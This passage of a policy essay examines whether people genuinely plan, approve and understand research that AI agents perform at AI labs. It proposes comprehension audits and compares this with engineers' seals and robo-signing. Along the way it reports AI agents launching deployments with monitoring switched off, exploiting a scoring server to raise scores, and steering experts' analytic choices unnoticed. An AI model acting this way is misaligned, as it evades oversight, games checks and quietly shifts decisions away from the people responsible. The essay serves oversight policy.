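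Some large decisions should be left off the list. Pistillo and colleagues mention shutting down agents or training runs as something a lab might reserve for people. But if a person had to authorize every shutdown, an automated monitor could not stop a run by itself, and delays like the two and a half hours that OpenAI's agent kept running would become normal. On the other hand, an agent with the power to stop runs could kill safety experiments it had a reason to dislike. A drafter could let software pause a run immediately but require a person to decide whether to cancel or resume it.

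Even a well-chosen list would leave out most of what changes a model. If agents made 200 changes to a training recipe, and each made training half a percent more efficient, together they would make it about 2.7 times as efficient (1.005²⁰⁰). Yet each would enter the recipe as an ordinary code change, as the text filter might. A lab could also keep a costly training run off the list by splitting it into smaller runs, just as it could split projects to get around a spending limit.

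Some reserved decisions may not look like decisions when someone makes them. Pistillo and colleagues list weakening oversight as a reserved decision, but they also point out that users of the software that blocks risky actions can change which categories it blocks and what exceptions it allows. An engineer tired of interruptions could loosen the oversight of hundreds of agents by editing one settings file, without anyone meeting to discuss it. Agents can also weaken oversight themselves, and Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. A list of reserved decisions would prevent such changes only if the lab also built its systems so that the changes could not take effect without a person's approval.

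The committee that approves the next training run could try to make up for the gap by reviewing everything agents have changed since the last one. The lab could list the 200 small changes with a line of explanation for each, probably written by an agent. But the committee would know what it was approving only if someone in the lab could explain what the changes do.

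## Understanding: testing whether the people responsible know what was done

Suppose the committee asks about the text filter, and the researcher who approved it can say only that the tests passed. The committee then knows that someone signed off on the filter, but not whether the saving is real, what the filter removed, or what to undo if the next model turns out to be bad at Welsh.

People who don't understand a piece of work can still refuse it, but they have no grounds for refusing one change and not another. A reviewer who refused one filter in ten at random would stop a tenth of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a human in the loop helps only if that person can "independently see into the loop". A researcher who knows the work only from an agent's summary can't do this, because any mistake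 the agent missed or hid will also be missing from the summary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what overseers need before they can act, including permission to intervene, the relevant skills, the willingness to use them and a correct understanding of the situation. Clicking "accept" six times shows only that a researcher has permission to intervene.

Understanding is the hardest of the three tests to write into law. An inspector can find a plan in a file and an approval in a log, but understanding comes in degrees and leaves no reliable record. It is also hard to test in AI research because nobody fully understands trained models. Engineers write the program that trains a model, but training sets billions of numbers that no person chose. A researcher may know exactly which pages the filter drops and still be unable to explain why the resulting model is worse at arithmetic. If a law required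 that explanation, every lab would fail, including those that used no AI agents.

### How much understanding is enough

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum, which they call the cognitive integrity threshold. It is the least understanding that a person in a particular role must keep, while AI helps with the work, for their oversight to mean anything. It has three parts:

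- Verification: the person can find an unsupported step or a contradiction in what the AI produced, however fluent it sounds. For the filter, that might mean noticing that the agents tested it only on English.
- Reconstruction: the person can rebuild the reasoning under time pressure without an AI summary. The researcher could explain why the filter drops pages under a certain length.
- Boundary awareness: the person recognizes when the evidence is too thin to go on. The researcher would see that results from small models do not justify using the filter on a model a thousand times larger.

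Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one part cannot make up for weakness in another. They do not require people to be able to do the work by hand. A programmer may forget a language's syntax but must still be able to reason about how the program could fail.

Nobody appears to have located the threshold. Lin and colleagues give no value for any job, and they leave it to future research to determine which abilities decline under which kinds of automation. They describe the threshold as a precondition for accountability, not a regulatory proposal.

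There may be no threshold. Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse abruptly, because a working AI hides what people have forgotten until something goes wrong. That would explain why people discover the loss suddenly, but their ability could still have faded gradually. In the anaesthesia data, harm to patients rose gradually as each physician covered more operations. If understanding declines in the same way, a legislature would have to choose a cut-off, as it does for drivers' blood alcohol.

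### Does working with AI erode understanding?

The best-known test is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomized trial from an Anthropic fellowship programme. The participants were 52 software developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution. All 52 then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

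The developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in a hundred trials. They did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs to catch an agent's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin suspect this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, against one) and had to fix them on their own.

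Some developers learned a lot while using AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Asked it again and again to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
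| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are very small, and the developers chose their own methods, so the keenest learners may have asked more questions. But the two highest scorers and the four who handed everything over all submitted AI-written code, so a record of who wrote the code would not have distinguished them.

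Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how well people understand a project they are responsible for, which is different from learning a new library. They asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a game resembling tic-tac-toe. Some students had an agent that edited their code directly, and others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built better websites but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

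Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time answered about 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let edits through by typing their next request. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average. Only a handful of students accepted edits each way, and the file-by-file reviewers knew more to begin with, so reviewing may help less than it appears to.

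Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured the same loss by planting faults in code. Each of their 35 participants wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chatbot, then looked for faults the experimenter had inserted into both programs and a third they had never seen. They found 88.5% of the faults in the code they had written by hand, 80% in the code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. On this test, their understanding of the AI-assisted code was therefore about three-fifths of the way from their understanding of unfamiliar code to their understanding of code they had written by hand.

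Of the 33 participants whose ratings were available, 18 said they understood the handwritten and AI-assisted programs equally well. The ratings were somewhat informative, since people who rated their understanding higher tended to find faults faster. But a law that accepted a researcher's signed statement of understanding would miss part of the gap in understanding.

Other trials have produced conflicting results on whether AI harms learning, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. In a supervised study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant raised later scores on a test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants in all, access lowered later performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Across these results, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than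 people who asked for finished answers.

None of these experiments studied professional AI researchers on projects lasting months. Researchers at a lab know their field far better than students know web design, but their agents also do far more of the work than a chatbot does. The trials are a good reason to check whether lab staff understand what their agents produce, but only weak evidence that they do not. They also suggest that a regulator cannot tell whether staff understand the work from how much AI a lab uses, and would have to question them.

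### How a comprehension audit would work

Nuclear plant operators must pass examinations before they may do their jobs, but they work with machines whose theory is well established. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar examination for AI research, a six-step "comprehension audit" that would test a team on a particular piece of work rather than on general knowledge.

1. Choose a contribution. This is a unit of work that changes what the lab builds or believes, such as a new dataset, a finished experiment or a change to the training recipe. The text filter would count as one contribution, however many agents worked on it. The auditors are outside experts with staff-like access. They may choose at random, by importance, or because of a warning sign, such as a team that produces more code while its reviewers comment less.
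2. Prepare in secret. The auditors study the code, the results and the records of decisions, and plan their questions without telling the team.
3. Give short notice. The team learns of the audit only when the auditors schedule a meeting, which should be too soon for anyone to make up for what they do not know. If the meeting does not happen in time, the contribution goes on hold until it does.
4. Hold an oral examination, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. Anyone who learned something after finishing the work has to disclose it.
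5. Grade the team with a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect, but nobody has to know everything. A team that has just lost its expert might receive a conditional pass and a deadline for someone else to learn the subject.
6. Act on the grade. After a failure, the lab must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including systems that only its own staff would use, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. Repeated failures would cost the unit its authority to release anything and require the lab to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force in the meantime.

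The required depth varies by subject, which is how Bodkin and colleagues deal with the problem that nobody fully understands trained models.

| Depth | Subjects | Questions about the text filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, the behaviour of the code, how the team made its decisions | Which pages does it drop? Why that minimum length? What else did the agents try? |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis behind them | How did the team measure quality? Did any run give an odd result? |
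| Limited | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour | Why is the new model worse at arithmetic? "We don't know" is acceptable if the rest of the field doesn't know either. |

No lab has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. Their two worked examples are fictional, and Claude drafted them before the researchers edited them.

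In one example, a team has built a system that runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best model. The team leader describes the design fluently. When asked what happens if a run stops early, the leader says the system leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague then opens the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median from the other runs, so a failed run could be promoted. Nobody present knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails the test, even though people had reviewed every code change. With a fixed questionnaire, the questioning might have ended at the leader's first answer.

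In the other example, an engineer cannot explain a six-point swing in a test result. The engineer reran the test, got a normal score and published it, but under questioning admits that the rerun does not justify discarding the first result. The engineer passes, because the audit is a test of understanding and poor scientific judgement is met with advice. This gives people a reason to admit mistakes. It also means a team could pass with a badly run or dangerous experiment, as long as its members could explain what they had done.

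### Cramming, blame and cost

A team that knew little about its work when approving it could study before the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues guard against this with short notice, unplanned follow-up questions and records from the time of the approval. These should work well for a project with hundreds of agent runs but would be weaker for the text filter, which an able researcher might learn overnight. The lab would at least gain someone who understood the filter, but it would gain no one who understood the contributions that the auditors did not pick.

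People may also get help from AI during the examination. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to confirm that participants were complying. A written test that staff took at their own desks would have the same problem, which is a good reason to hold the examination face to face.

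A second worry is that the audits would make scapegoats of staff. A researcher running 30 agents on a deadline may have had no time to read the work, yet would be the one who could not answer the audit's questions. Bodkin and colleagues borrow Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. In their design, a failed audit does not affect anyone's performance review, and an executive has to fix the problem. Lin and colleagues go further, arguing that if a job makes it impossible to understand the work, responsibility should move to the people who designed the job.

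Both ideas put the formal penalty on the right people, but colleagues could still resent the researcher whose answer delayed a flagship model by a month. That resentment could discourage honest answers, so a law would probably need to protect staff from retaliation as well as discipline.

The audits would take a modest amount of work. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of 22 audits over about three months, which would have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure if one in ten contributions would fail. They expect it to take around 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. Finding auditors may be harder than funding them, since they need to know as much as the researchers they examine.

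Preparing for audits that might never happen would take more time than the audits themselves, because any contribution could be picked and researchers would have to understand all of them. At OpenAI's ratio, they would have at most 84 minutes for each agent workday. A lab that took the audits seriously would have to run fewer agents or have them produce work that people can follow more quickly. The second option is realistic, since students in Balepur and colleagues' study understood their agents' code better when it was shorter. But a lab racing its competitors would still lose some speed, and a legislator who wants to slow automated research might count that as a benefit.

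The prospect of an audit could also change people's behaviour, even if no audit takes place. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

### The engineer's seal

Engineers have long had rules about signing other people's work. In the United States, a licensed engineer who puts a personal seal on the plans for a structure such as a bridge takes professional responsibility for them. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that the engineer should have "responsible charge" of the work, meaning direct control and personal supervision. The engineer takes part from conception to completion and either makes the engineering decisions or directs the people who make them.

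In North Carolina, engineers commit misconduct if they seal another person's work without having had responsible charge of it (*21 N.C. Admin. Code 56.1101*). The New Jersey Administrative Code has a similar ban. When several professionals contribute to one document there, each must seal it and identify their own part.

A case before NSPE's ethics board closely resembles the position of a researcher with too many agents. A chief engineer's firm was designing so many projects that the engineer could not review every design in detail, but the engineer sealed the plans anyway, trusting the people the firm had hired. The board defined responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision, which trust in one's staff does not provide. In a 1964 case that NSPE still cites, a state health department told an assistant to sign an absent engineer's name on plans the engineer had never seen.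 The board found nothing unusual in engineers signing their subordinates' work if they were familiar with it, so the signer's knowledge mattered more than who had drawn the plans.

States differ on whether an engineer may take responsibility for finished work by reviewing it. Utah's statute (reproduced by the legal database CounselStack) allows this after a thorough review and any necessary corrections. Alabama's rule (reproduced by the law firm Baker Donelson) allows it after a review "in sufficient depth" to assume responsibility. Both apply to documents that another licensed professional prepared. An AI agent has no licence, so an engineer sealing an agent's plans in these states would presumably have to supervise the agent.

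A research law on this model would be stricter than a comprehension audit. A researcher who spent two days examining a filter that an agent had built unprompted could pass the audit, but would not have been in responsible charge from conception to completion. The same would be true of the three mathematicians who simplified an AI's spanning-tree algorithm.

Some engineers still break the rule, and state boards evidently enforce it. PDHonline, which publishes training courses for engineers, lists sealing work they did not directly supervise among the most common violations in the boards' disciplinary notices. The list gives no numbers and does not explain how boards discover violations. The NSPE cases are ethics opinions, not licence proceedings, so they show what the profession condemns but not how severely it punishes violations.

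AI researchers, unlike engineers, have no licence to lose, so a legislature that copied the engineer's seal would have to license them or attach some other penalty to a false signature. The evidence would also be weaker, because nobody can check a text filter on paper the way a second engineer can check whether a beam will hold.

### When a computer can check the work

The strongest objection to testing understanding is that people may not need to understand work that a machine has verified. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge found it with Claude. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*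 (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof was 17 million lines long. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 17 working years to read it. But Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). People still had to confirm that the statement at the top of the file was the Riemann hypothesis and not some easier claim, but they did not have to understand the 17 million lines to know that the hypothesis is true.

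A law requiring deep human understanding of every result would therefore have held back a correct proof without improving accuracy. Some AI R&D could also be exempt from such a requirement. For example, a computer can sometimes prove that a faster version of a program always gives the same output as the slow one, and then nobody needs to follow how the agent sped it up.

Most machine-learning experiments have no such check, because their conclusions do not follow from definitions. The claim that a filter saves a fifth of the cost without losing quality depends on the behavior of much larger models, on what people will ask them to do, and on whether the tests measure quality properly. A computer can rerun the experiment and confirm the number, but it cannot prove that the researchers have interpreted it correctly. In the weak-supervisor project, for example, some agents raised their scores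 by exploiting the scoring server, and a program that checked only the scores would have accepted them.

Another option is to have a second AI review the first one's work. AI reviewers can miss things too, since coding agents can struggle to understand code, as *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) shows. Bodkin and colleagues would let AI assist human reviewers but not replace them until someone makes a strong case that replacing them is safe.

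Human readers also miss many faults, as participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment did with a third of those in code they had never seen. An AI reviewer may already do better on some kinds of code, so catching bugs alone would be a weak reason for people to understand the work. They also need to understand it to decide what to do with a result. Even if the filter were proven to save money, the lab would still have to decide whether to spend the savings on a larger model, and whether losing most of the Welsh text is acceptable. To make the second decision, someone at the lab has to know that the filter removes Welsh.

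## How a sign-off becomes nominal, and how one can be staged

Sign-offs can become nominal gradually, without anyone intending it. A researcher who clicks "accept" six times without opening a file may have started out reading everything. A lab can also stage sign-offs, arranging nominal ones on purpose to satisfy a rule. The logs may look the same in both cases, but an overworked researcher needs a different remedy from a company that hired someone to click.

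### When the machine is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. People overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the agent's summary does not mention that the Welsh text is missing and the researcher does not notice. They also follow a wrong recommendation even when they have better evidence.

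Expertise does not reliably prevent these mistakes. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the aid, though six people are too few to show how common the effect is.

People also miss more faults when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

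Checking also finds fewer faults as agents improve. Suppose a researcher needs half an hour to check each piece of an agent's work. If one piece in a hundred has a serious fault, the researcher will find one fault for every 50 hours of checking. If only one in a thousand does, finding one takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. A researcher with other things to do will reasonably start to skim.

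In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This does not prove that they click without reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. It would be more useful to know how many dangerous requests they refused and how many they approved. Anthropic saw a risk that people would stop paying attention to so many prompts, and it built a mode in which an AI classifier decides instead. A law that required a human click for every action would forbid that mode and bring back the same risk.

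### A trial with a hidden coin flip

People can also read the work, think about it and still reach the conclusion the agent was pushing them toward. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomized trial of this with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end its advice service. The work took about an hour with Claude Code, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial.

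The participants were not beginners. About 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience, and all had passed a test of causal inference, according to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). They had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible answers:

- whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of operating cost;
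- whether to track how farms changed after joining or to compare members with non-members directly, with statistical adjustments;
- whether to estimate the effect on the farms that joined or on the whole cooperative;
- whether to count every farm equally or give large farms more weight.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. Instructions hidden from the participants required the agent to make an honest case for that answer, without falsifying data, and to change its answer if the data clearly pointed the other way.

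People agreed with the agent 86% of the time, but without its influence they would have agreed about half the time. Of those who had already taken a side before the agent gave its opinion, 60% switched when it disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

The agent was also randomly assigned a view on the final recommendation, which had a smaller effect of 17 points that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). But the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, and each decision about method could move the estimate by several points. The coin flips for the four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

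Afterwards, participants correctly recalled most of their decisions, and over half said they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The Transmitter describes a similar pattern in a study where researchers showed manipulated asking prices to estate agents and students. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as the students, but most of the estate agents denied it, unlike the students, who admitted it.

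Pistillo and colleagues cite the trial as a reason to doubt that formal human authorization guarantees a human decision. The trial also creates a problem for the three tests of human direction. The analysts chose a method, could have refused the agent's advice and could explain what they had done. They might pass a comprehension audit by giving the agent's reasons, which were good. Their sign-offs were not nominal, because they had examined the work, but most of the method had been decided at random.

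Both answers in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The cooperative was fictional and participants had nothing at stake in it, so a researcher with a theory to defend might resist the agent more. The team registered its analysis plan only after 17 people had started, though that is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. Only 11 people worked without it, so 55% is six people, and those 11 may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even so, a rule against taking an agent's advice could make research less accurate as well as more independent.

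The larger danger is that many teams will use the same model. If it leans towards one method, dozens of apparently independent results could lean the same way, including results about whether the model itself is safe. The researchers suggest having agents present the best case for both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first looks weak by itself, given how many people dropped a view they already held.

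### Pressure to keep the agents moving

People who want to check may feel that they don't have time. Suppose a project takes ten days, including one for human approval. Skipping approval saves a tenth of the time. Once agents have cut the other nine days to one, skipping approval halves the time. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to push companies to hand over the remaining human steps, since each one takes up a larger share of the project as the others speed up. The researcher has agents sitting idle until approval is given, and perhaps a colleague asking why the results are late.

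Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, agents working interactively with staff at Anthropic logged six hours for every employee hour. The company has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. That may be the right choice for running agents, but it could also leave fewer people able to find a fault in the code.

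Some staff have noticed the drift in themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and said, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning from a developer's safety documentation that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

In a 1997 paper on organizations, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who knows much less than a subordinate will usually approve what the subordinate proposes, and may be right to. The manager then has formal authority, but the subordinate has real authority. AI agents that design a lab's experiments and write up the results are in the subordinate's position.

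### A steady review rate and falling attention

Code review records on GitHub show what this drift can look like from outside. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a change as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

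The table leaves out accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. The rows on change size and comments per change come from dividing the study's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines in a reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
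| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Reviewers were about as likely as before to look at an ordinary change, but their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the earlier rate, or 36% for changes with signs of AI use. Most of the fall came from larger changes, since comments per change fell by only about a quarter while the average change without detected AI grew by two-thirds. A reviewer who gives every change roughly the same attention, as reviewers did in 2024, now spreads it over many more lines.

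Fewer comments do not always mean less care, because AI reviewers may catch small mistakes first, some of the extra lines are in generated files that nobody needs to read, and colleagues may discuss a change in a chat. The study also undercounts AI use, because many tools leave no trace. Still, earlier research that Bodkin and colleagues cite found that participation in code review predicts how many defects turn up after release.

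A rule could easily use the wrong row of the table. If a law required people to review at least three-quarters of the changes to a lab's code, the projects with 79% would pass, just as they would have in 2024. The law would count a ten-second click the same as an afternoon of careful review, whether the change had six lines or 20,000. Existing certificates have a similar weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but Bodkin and colleagues note that certification checks whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand the work.

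The result also depends on which changes the lab counts. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but under 30% from February 2026 on and 20% in June. In projects active throughout the study, the typical rate was about 40%, so part of the fall comes from newer projects joining. The study chose the accounts by volume alone, so some may run simple scripts that need little review.

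These accounts' share of merged changes grew from under 5% to 15%. With them included, the overall review rate fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026, which would fail the three-quarters rule. A lab could pass again by classing the accounts as automated maintenance and excluding them, and could then move more of its agents' work into them.

### Four ways to stage a sign-off

A lab that wants to satisfy a rule without slowing down has several options. Suppose it runs 1,000 projects a year, each about the size of the text filter, and the law requires a person to plan, approve and understand every one. Doing this properly takes a researcher three working days per project. The hours below are invented, but the proportions are plausible.

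| Arrangement | Human time per project | Human time per year | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real direction | 24 hours | 24,000 hours | A plan, six approvals and someone who can explain the project |
| An agent's plan under a person's name | 5 minutes | 83 hours | A plan dated before the work began |
| Approval in batches of 20 | 30 seconds | 8 hours | Six approvals for every project |
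| A signatory who cannot refuse | 1.8 hours | 1,800 hours | Six approvals by a full-time reviewer |
| Six people who each check one step | 3 hours | 3,000 hours | Six approvals by people who read what they signed |

Borrowing the agent's plan is the easiest way to stage human direction. An agent writes a two-page plan for trimming the training text, and the researcher saves it under their own name. The file would look the same if the researcher had spent a day improving the agent's draft. Because the plan is probably good, the lab may not feel that it is cheating.

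Batch approval takes the least effort because one click covers 20 projects. It can be legitimate, as when someone approves 20 routine updates to the same software. It becomes staging when a manager knows that the 20 projects are unrelated and that nobody could have considered them together.

The third arrangement gives a signatory enough time to read but no real power to refuse. The lab can discourage refusals without forbidding them, by requiring a three-page justification and a meeting with the head of research for each one, while an approval takes a click. It can also choose a junior employee as signatory, one whose bonus depends on launch dates. After a few months the signatory will probably stop refusing, and the lab can say that it never overruled anyone.

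Splitting the responsibility is harder to condemn because each person does real work. One checks that the code matches the plan, another that the test scores are good and another that the project stayed within budget. None of them has to check which pages the filter removes, so nobody is responsible for the loss of the Welsh text. Large projects need a division of labour, and a comprehension audit would allow it. But somebody has to combine what each person knows, and a lab can avoid trouble by never giving anyone that job.

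The 24,000 hours of real direction are the work of about 13 full-time researchers, which a leading lab could easily afford. The delay would be a bigger burden. If agents finish a project in two days and direction adds three, a line of research in which each project builds on the last goes through 73 rounds a year instead of 182, even if the lab runs other projects while it waits.

### The robo-signing affair

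American mortgage companies used several of these arrangements at once. In about half of US states, a lender has to go to court to repossess a home. To win without a trial, it usually files an affidavit, in which an employee swears from personal knowledge that the borrower owes the money. After house prices collapsed in the late 2000s, lenders needed huge numbers of these affidavits.

Jeffrey Stephan, who signed foreclosure documents for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 a month, or about one a minute over 21 eight-hour days. Beth Cottrell of JPMorgan Chase testified that she and seven other managers together signed about 18,000 a month. Working the same hours, they had about four and a half minutes for each document, but they too lacked personal knowledge of the facts. The press called the practice "robo-signing", although people signed the documents by hand.

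The documents reached Stephan already written, he signed them in bulk, and he relied on others to have checked the figures. If checking each one had taken him half an hour, GMAC would have needed about 30 people to do his job.

Thomas Cox, a retired Maine lawyer working as a volunteer, exposed the practice while helping a homeowner whom GMAC was trying to evict. He doubted that Stephan, who had signed the affidavit, knew anything about the case, and questioned him under oath in June 2010. Stephan admitted that he did not check whether the supporting documents were attached and that he signed without a notary present. In September GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders soon halted foreclosures. A Florida court had already sanctioned GMAC over similar affidavits in 2006.

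In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent company, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was relief for borrowers, such as smaller loans, and about $5 billion was cash. People who had lost their homes received roughly $1,500 each. Lorraine Brown, who ran a document company called DocX, received the best-known prison sentence, five years. DocX employees had signed other people's names, and the company had produced more than a million fraudulent documents.

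The lenders mainly argued that the borrowers really had stopped paying. Federal regulators reviewed about 2,800 files and found that this was generally true, but they also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for instance because the law protected a borrower on military service. A lab could defend its staged approvals in the same way, since most of the filters that nobody read would probably work. But the signer was supposed to catch the exceptions, which nobody can do in one minute per document.

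The comparison is less encouraging about enforcement. Every foreclosure had an opponent with a home to lose, yet the practice went on for years before a lawyer asked the right questions, and a text filter has no such opponent.

### Making someone answer for the signature

One response is to hold signers personally liable for false sign-offs. After accounting frauds at companies including Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in each quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed it and know of no material falsehood in it. They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. Under section 906, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20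 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful.

The word "knowingly" makes convictions difficult. Richard Scrushy, who had run the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy argued that they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The head of a lab could similarly argue that AI agents had hidden the faults in an experiment.

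A research law could avoid part of this problem by having people certify what they did instead of whether the research was sound. A researcher may not know that a filter removes Welsh, but does know whether they opened the list of removed pages. If the sign-off said "I examined a sample of the removed text", a researcher who had not done so would have to lie to sign it. This would not expose deference like that in the coin-flip trial, where people did the reading and still adopted the agent's view.

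There is some evidence that accountability makes people check. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers do a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from automation bias. But accountability may be hard to impose on professionals. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect, though pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing warning signs that had never appeared, so a reviewer's honest account of what they checked may still be wrong.

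The threat of punishment may therefore work better on the people who design the review system than on the reviewers. Punishing the wrong person could also do harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

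A 2018 accident shows how this can happen. One of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention for the crash, but also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, leaving the driver alone in a job in which inattention was likely.

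A badly written certification law could make staged sign-offs more attractive. A lab that hired a signatory with no power to refuse would get its approvals and also someone to prosecute if a project went wrong. To prevent this, the law could hold reviewers liable only for false statements about what they had done, and only if they had the time and authority to review properly. An executive would be responsible for the review system, as under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and would certify how many projects each reviewer handled, how many hours they had and what happened when they refused.

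## What an outside inspector could check

An executive who had to certify reviewers' hours would take the figures from the lab's records, so an inspector would need a way to test those records. Suppose an inspector arrives three months after the text filter entered the training recipe and asks to what extent a person planned, approved and understood the project. The lab can offer five kinds of evidence, and the table gives the most each could establish if genuine.

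| Evidence | Planning | Approval | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history and authorship tags | Whether a written plan existed before the code did | Who merged the filter into the recipe | Nothing directly |
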